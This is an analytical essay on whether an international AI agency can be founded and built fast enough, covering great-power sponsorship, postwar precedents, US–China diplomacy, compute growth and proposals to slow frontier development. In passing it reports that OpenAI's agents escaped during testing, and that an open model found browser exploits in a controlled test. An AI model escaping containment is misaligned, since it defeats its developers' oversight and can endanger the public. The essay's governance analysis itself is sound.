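Even a small team of AI investigators would need the consent of the governments whose companies it investigated, and for frontier models that mostly means the United States and China. Many political scientists think international organizations in general work only if a great power sponsors them. The American government opposes a central AI agency. China supports global governance in principle and has proposed its own organization.

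### The theory

The best-known version of the argument that international cooperation needs a powerful backer is hegemonic stability theory. Charles Kindleberger, an American economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so severe because Britain was no longer able to steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Stability benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so most would rather leave others to provide it. But a country has a reason to provide it alone if its own benefit outweighs the whole burden.

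Suppose an agency would cost 100 a year and bring benefits worth 120. If one state receives 110 of the benefits, it can pay the whole bill and still be 10 ahead. If two states receive 60 each, neither will pay alone, but both gain by splitting the cost. If twenty states receive 6 each, at least 17 must share the bill to come out ahead, and each will be tempted to leave it to the others.

Duncan Snidal, who co-wrote the work on institutional choice discussed earlier, pointed out in 1985 that a small group can replace a single dominant state. AI is closest to the case with two states, the United States and China. Contributing money would be easier for them than opening their laboratories and accepting limits, and each would need to believe that the other was doing the same.

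Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the power that founded them. The WHO fits this so far, having lost its largest funder and kept operating. If he is right, a sponsor matters most when an institution is being founded, which is the stage AI governance has reached.

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) applies a related argument to economic regulation. Drezner measures power by the size of a state's market, because other countries and their companies cannot afford to lose access to a large one. Global rules are effective, he argues, only when the great powers agree on them. He distinguishes four outcomes:

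| | Other states mostly agree with the great powers | Other states object |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree with each other** | Harmonized standards, which nearly everyone follows | Club standards, which the great powers set in a small forum and press on the rest |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards, for which each side recruits allies | Sham standards, which exist on paper and go unenforced |

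AI belongs in the bottom row for now. But Drezner's great powers in 2007 were the United States and the European Union. The EU still has a large market but few frontier developers, so a body that included it would have more power by Drezner's measure than by a count of advanced models. The theory also risks being true by definition if an agency counts as effective only when the great powers obey it.

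### Three postwar attempts

**The Baruch Plan.** In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. On 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission. An international authority would own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to weapons and would inspect every country. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

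Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out inspection. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. At the end of December, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

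The plan had a powerful sponsor, and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger obvious. But it required the Soviet Union to stop its program while the United States still had bombs and would always know how to build them. An AI treaty that preserved the current ranking of developers would give China a similar reason to refuse.

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much less ambitious agency, which became the IAEA. Countries with nuclear material would contribute some of it for peaceful use elsewhere. The Soviet Union first wanted a promise not to use nuclear weapons, then dropped that condition and joined the twelve-country talks that revised the draft statute in Washington in 1956. The agency opened in 1957.

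The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the IAEA partly because it did not restrict their own weapons. Even so, Soviet delegates opposed its early safeguards rules, and inspections expanded only after the Soviet Union changed its position in the 1960s. China did not join until 1984, so the agency worked for 27 years without one of the five recognized nuclear powers, though the two superpowers, which mattered most, were members from the start.

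A sponsor can also abandon its own project, as the United States did with the International Trade Organization. American officials proposed it in 1945 and led the negotiations, and 53 countries signed its charter in Havana in March 1948. Protectionists in the United States thought the charter opened the American market too far, while many business groups that favored free trade thought it contained too many exceptions. A House committee held hearings in 1950, but neither chamber voted on the charter. That December the Truman administration stopped asking Congress to approve it, and other governments, most of which had been waiting for the United States, gave up too. The provisional GATT continued without the organization.

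For AI, an American president's support would therefore not be enough. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and Congress can refuse to fund an agency the president has joined. All three cases fit the theory, but the IAEA case also suggests that great powers may back an agency because it requires little of them.

### What smaller states have built alone

In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines within fourteen months. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has nearly disappeared, even though the treaty has only a small support office and no permanent inspectors.

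The ban on anti-personnel mines is weakest where members fear a neighbor that never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave.

The International Criminal Court is a stronger institution, with a treaty, a permanent staff, regular dues and judges whose warrants its members must carry out. Governments adopted its statute in Rome in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with the United States and China voting against. The court came into being in 2002, after 60 states had ratified the statute. It therefore shows that smaller states can found a central organization by themselves.

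But the court has no police and depends on governments to make arrests. In 2023 it issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Mongolia, a member, received him the next year and let him leave. In 2025 the Philippines handed over a former president, Rodrigo Duterte, although it had left the court by then. That year the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several judges, largely because of the court's case against Israeli leaders. The sanctions barred American banks and companies from doing business with them.

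Smaller states can therefore create an agency, govern themselves through it and change what many countries regard as acceptable, but they have not been able to make a great power submit to one. This limitation matters much more for frontier AI, where one uncontrolled system could harm every country, than for landmines, where clearing a field in Mozambique saves lives whatever the United States does.

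### What the two governments say

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He repeated this at the Delhi summit in February 2026, arguing that bureaucracy and central control would spoil the benefits of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

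The Council met again on 23 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped. Kratsios now accepted international dialogue, provided it did not "drift toward global governance". This was a slight change, since he still opposed the global governance that an agency would require. In Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

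The American government wants international standards that follow from American technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a plan to export American models, chips and rules together until other countries adopt them as the norm. Drezner's theory would predict this behavior from a state with a large market and no agreement with its main rival.

The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position at the September 2026 meeting as the opposite of the American one. China backed shared governance, and five days later its foreign ministry said the UN should have the central role, Xinhua reported. A Chinese vice foreign minister had similarly told the Security Council the year before that countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's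 High-level Meeting* (2025)).

China has risked little by voicing support so far, because American opposition makes it unlikely that anyone will test that support. None of these statements offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. China would probably also want something in return. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, cited a Chinese-sponsored UN resolution that urges countries to lift excessive export controls. The United States regards its controls on advanced chips as a way to protect its lead.

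France argued that AI belongs on the Security Council's agenda because the technology makes the expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. But the Council is unlikely to found an agency, because the United States and China can each veto a resolution. They can also veto a candidate for Secretary-General, and one contender for that post called in September for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons (AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)).

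Some American executives asked the Council for more than their government would accept. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast reporting of incidents and common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify commitments (Xinhua). Industry support helped with the ozone treaty and might soften American opposition to an AI agency, although an agency that the leading developers helped design could also protect them from competitors.

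### China's proposed organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and his government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. The organization still has no founding treaty in force and no formal members. In a 2025 statement, Shen invited all sincere and willing countries to join the preparatory work, so China did not limit participation to its allies.

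China has described three broad tasks for the organization: cooperating on research and innovation, widening developing countries' access to AI, and coordinating rules and technical standards. Inspection is not among them, so if the organization opened on these terms, it would be closer to a development and standards body than to the IAEA.

An organization that China founded and hosted would have a sponsor able to provide money and a headquarters, which the Network and the summits lack. It could also appeal to the many developing countries that belong to few of the existing AI initiatives. But it would struggle to attract the United States, and without American members it could not oversee most of the leading developers.

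### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The most concrete cooperation on AI between the two powers began in trade talks. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue during economic consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries could continue the dialogue and should work together against misuse of AI (Xinhua).

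The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the Chinese text uses wording similar to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Both texts leave out most of the details.

| Subject | What the governments have said | What they have left open |
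|---|---|---|
| Scope | The United States calls the subject "super intelligence"; China calls it AI | Whether both terms cover the same systems |
| Next meeting | "By November" in the American text, "in November" in the Chinese one | The date and the level of the officials |
| Incidents | The channel is for serious ones | What counts as serious, and whether military systems are included |
| Warnings | The American side expects them to be prompt | A deadline and the information a warning must contain |
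| Operation | Either side can alert the other | Who answers, and what both sides do next |

On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that there was no threshold for incidents, and neither government had published one by mid-November. Christopher LaRoche warned, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a technical failure could look like an attack. The channel is meant to prevent that kind of mistake, so the lack of a threshold is more serious than the lack of a meeting date.

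It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn 2026). On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which he expected to cover methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

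Trump and Xi did meet there on 19 November. Xinhua reported that Xi called for better coordination on AI safety and that Trump named superintelligence as an area for more cooperation, but it did not mention a separate round of the dialogue. Five days later, Gilad Abiri (2026) repeated in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the governments had scheduled the round for November, but did not say that it had happened. Officials may have counted the leaders' discussion as the round, or they may have missed the date.

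The Shenzhen meeting did produce a new commitment, by the American account. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which would be very different promises. Xinhua reported only Xi's broader statement that AI must stay under human control. The commitment resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Neither agreement includes a way to check compliance.

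A channel can be useful without verification. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed several arms control agreements over the next decade. But a channel doesn't help if one side won't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal relationship (ABC News).

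### Rival blocs

Rival blocs would require the least change from current policy. On 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to ideological divisions and "closed and exclusive" groups when asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, apparently the San Francisco Declaration (China News Service 2026, in Chinese). AsiaOne reports that on the same day the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

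Each bloc could centralize a good deal. An American-led group could share security rules, tests and chip controls, while the Chinese organization set standards and supplied technology to its members. Its members might even accept binding duties, as the International Energy Agency's members did. But neither side would inspect the other, so the race between them would continue.

Many countries would also resist choosing between the blocs. The United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Such countries could help maintain some common standards across the blocs, but they could not make the United States or China accept limits.

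### A body of middle powers

The governments behind the Call could create an organization themselves, as the landmine treaty's supporters did. It could run an incident hub, pay for shared testing and help members negotiate with companies. It could also set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets. If the EU took part, few large developers would want to lose access to those markets.

Market conditions would not cover everything. OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, before anyone could buy the model involved, so the conditions would have to include how companies train and test models at home. Some companies might accept this to keep their customers. The American government could object, and many members depend on American models and chips. The American sanctions on the International Criminal Court show that the government is willing to punish an organization it considers hostile.

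Middle powers that set up their own body might also hope that the great powers would join later. The landmine treaty and the court are discouraging precedents, since the United States, China and Russia are still outside both more than twenty years after each took effect. China's late entry into the IAEA is more encouraging, but that agency already had two superpowers behind it.

### A bilateral core

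The third route would start with an agreement between the United States and China that other countries later joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty developed in roughly this way. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then bargained for firmer promises on peaceful technology and disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature the next year.

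This is the only one of the three routes that would cover most frontier developers from the start, but it is also the furthest from present policy. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. As long as the US government sees the lead as a safety measure, it would regard an agreement that reduced the lead as a danger as well as a sacrifice.

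The two governments could start with agreements that barely affect the lead in AI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The governments could also adopt Amodei's proposed ban on AI for biological weapons, because neither gains from making such weapons easier for terrorists to build. Other countries could join these agreements without waiting for a treaty on training. But such agreements could accumulate for years without creating a staff or inspectorate, and the United States would still need Senate approval for a treaty.

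### Whether agreement between them would be enough

Some critics doubt that an agency could do its job even if both powers backed it. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru (2026) that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because verification is technically almost impossible. Developers keep their most advanced work secret, the technology has a huge number of users, and it spreads quickly into many civilian and military systems. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that AI raises too many unrelated problems for a single agency to handle well, and that the UN should therefore update the institutions it has.

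Nabil's objection applies mainly to an agency with a very broad mandate. A body that only oversaw frontier training would not have to deal with copyright or school software. Kozyulin's objection is harder to answer. The IAEA does not track every use of radiation, and an AI agency could also focus on the large data centers that frontier training requires, which are difficult to hide. But unlike uranium, stolen model weights can be copied at almost no cost. An agency could therefore verify limits on training and still have little control over models that already exist.

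Counting chips may become harder too. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under license, because it was building its own supply chain. He thought it was probably many years behind. Today, inspectors could learn much about China's computing power from the sales records of a few foreign companies. If China made its own advanced chips in large numbers, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, which only the Chinese government could give them.

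## Whether institutions can centralize as fast as AI advances

Even if the United States and China agreed tomorrow to admit AI inspectors, governments would still have to negotiate a text, adopt it, bring it into force and train people before inspections could start, while companies went on building better models. In mid-2026 the UN's scientific panel described AI as "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. How much the delay matters for a future agency depends on how long each stage takes and how far AI advances in the meantime.

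### From first call to working inspectors

The table divides five agreements into stages. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons.

| Agreement | First call to negotiation | Negotiation to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Entry into force to first inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
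| Chernobyl notification convention | 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | No inspectors |
| IAEA Statute | About 3 months | 2 years 7 months | 9 months | About 5 years |
| INF Treaty | 2 years | 6 years | 6 months | 1 month |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years | 12 years | 4 years 8 months | Just over 1 month |
| Pandemic Agreement | 8 months | 3 years 5 months | Not in force after 18 months | No inspectors planned |

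The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The pandemic row begins with the leaders' appeal of March 2021, fourteen months after the WHO declared an emergency. The missile row begins in December 1979, when NATO offered talks. The chemical row begins in 1968, when disarmament negotiators in Geneva began discussing chemical weapons.

The three agreements that led to inspections each took more than eight years to get from the first call to the first inspection, and the only agreement reached quickly did not create any inspectors.

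Negotiation took up most of that time only for the INF Treaty. The chemical weapons talks took as long to begin as to finish, and the IAEA was delayed about five years after it opened because its members still had to agree on safeguards rules. The two arms control treaties had no such long delay at the end. American and Soviet negotiators wrote detailed inspection rules into the INF Treaty, and the United States set up an inspection agency in January 1988, before the Senate had approved the treaty.

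Inspectors can arrive much sooner when a country has no choice. On 3 April 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors were in the country by mid-May. But Iraq had just lost a war, and none of the Council's permanent members voted against the order. Nobody could impose inspections on the United States or China in this way.

### How much computing power grows during the delay

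Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If the trend continues, it will grow 2.5ᵗ-fold over *t* years. The last column uses a much slower rate of 1.5-fold a year.

| Delay | What took that long | Growth at 2.5-fold a year | Growth at 1.5-fold a year |
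|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Chernobyl accident to adoption of the conventions | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3.6 years | Eisenhower's proposal to the IAEA Statute's entry into force | 27-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 5.3 years | COVID-19 emergency to adoption of the Pandemic Agreement | 130-fold | 8.6-fold |

Suppose officials designed a register of AI chips to handle one quarter's sales at the time it was first proposed. If setting it up took as long as founding the IAEA did, the chips sold each quarter would provide 27 times as much computing power by the time the register opened. The number of chips to record would grow by less, because each new generation is faster.

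The 130-fold figure extrapolates a trend that may not hold, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast. Growth has already slowed once, from roughly sixfold in 2023 by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also found some signs of further slowing, but these were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Five more years of 2.5-fold growth would require enormous increases in chip production, electricity and investment.

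The figure could also be too low for some purposes. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents grew faster because newer chips run them better than their raw speed suggests.

More importantly, chip sales do not measure danger, because the same chips can run a tutoring service or a cyberattack, and a model that needs few chips can still have dangerous abilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. An agency founded three years from now could not recall the copies people already have.

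However, an agency does not have to grow as fast as chip sales. Auditing ten companies takes about as many auditors after their data centers double in size, and a treaty can let its members tighten limits without ratifying it again, as the ozone treaty does. The delay does the most harm at the start, when a company may release a dangerous model before any international body has the authority to examine it.

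### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR first estimated in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in 2024. Even if the doubling time stayed at seven months, the horizon would grow about 1.6-fold in five months and about 70-fold in the 3.6 years the IAEA took.

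METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

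Equal multiples of task length do not always mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The Epoch Capabilities Index also points to fast growth. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the score expected from an earlier trend for reasoning models.

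In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is a problem for any treaty whose duties begin at a certain level of capability. Negotiators may agree on a test that can no longer measure the newest models by the time the treaty takes effect.

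### Shortening the delay

A temporary secretariat can do much of an agency's early work before its treaty is in force. The WHO's interim commission took over disease reporting eighteen months before the WHO existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention's preparatory commission spent four years training inspectors and writing procedures, so inspections could begin soon after the treaty took effect.

Borrowing staff is faster still. The American agency for missile inspections drew its first staff largely from the armed forces, and governments lent experts for the inspections in Iraq. An AI body could borrow testers from the national institutes in the Network and perhaps open within months. It would then depend on the lenders, who could recall their staff during a dispute. Britain and the United States would supply more of these testers than most other members.

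Governments can also apply rules provisionally. The founders of the International Energy Agency did this from November 1974, fourteen months before their agreement formally took effect.

AI could speed up verification. A model could compare chip sales with electricity use and satellite images to look for undeclared data centers, or read far more computer logs than human inspectors could. But AI judges proved unreliable in the Network's third testing exercise, so inspectors would have to test a model on cases where they already knew the answer. China and the United States would also be unlikely to accept findings from each other's models, so each might have to run its own on the same data.

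These methods mainly shorten the stages after adoption, and they cannot make governments agree. The pandemic talks were slow even with help from the WHO's permanent staff.

Limiting the number of parties may help more. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A bilateral agreement could therefore cover about four fifths of it without waiting for more than a hundred other governments. Even with only two parties, however, the INF Treaty took six years to negotiate.

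### Slowing AI down

The alternative is to give institutions more time. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives two main reasons: improving the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

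Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research and development continues during the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

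Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, because the wait would recur with each such model. If Anthropic continued the practice throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

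In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators and slow this process at every frontier company. Lifland says the law's waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and estimates that it would delay the two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they are based on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

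On those figures, the law would gain about as much time as governments needed to adopt the Chernobyl conventions, but far less than they needed to found the IAEA.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether a longer halt is possible. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and notes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

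If Lifland is right, supporters of an agency face a circular problem. They need a long slowdown to build the agency, but the leading countries would accept such a slowdown only under an agreement that somebody could verify. A short agreement between the United States and China might be a way out, if it used inspectors borrowed from both governments and covered few enough sites for the inspectors to start checking within months.

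### The one-year deadline from Barbados

At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At 2.5-fold annual growth, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter would more than double by that deadline.

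His request is not entirely clear. allAfrica quotes him the same day asking states only to "begin discussions", which they could easily do within a year. Xinhua reported that the summit's written call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. The next day he told the Security Council that states should be "working toward" a framework, and Xinhua's account mentions no deadline.

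To meet the stronger version, governments would have to take most of these steps by 23 November 2027:

1. Give someone a mandate to negotiate, most likely through a General Assembly resolution. The Global Dialogue cannot negotiate rules.
2. Choose between a treaty and a political text. Guterres asked for a "principles-based" framework, which suggests the second.
3. Agree on shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements.
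4. Decide who will carry out the independent oversight, who will pay for it, and what access companies must give.
5. Adopt the text.
6. If it is a treaty, ratify it and bring it into force.
7. Hire or borrow evaluators and begin work.

A political text could skip the sixth step, but then companies would give access only voluntarily or under national law. Guterres cannot finish the process because he leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not chosen his successor when he spoke.

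The UN's record on AI suggests that a year is very little time to set up an international institution. In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, but they took another eleven months to pass the resolution establishing both. Guterres launched the Dialogue a year after the Compact, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*. Its first session was in July 2026, more than 21 months after the Compact. Over that time, chip sales measured in computing power would have grown about fivefold.

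After Chernobyl, governments took about four months to go from a mandate to an adopted text. At that pace, a mandate as late as July 2027 would still produce a text in time. At the pace of the pandemic talks, a mandate this month would produce one in May 2030.
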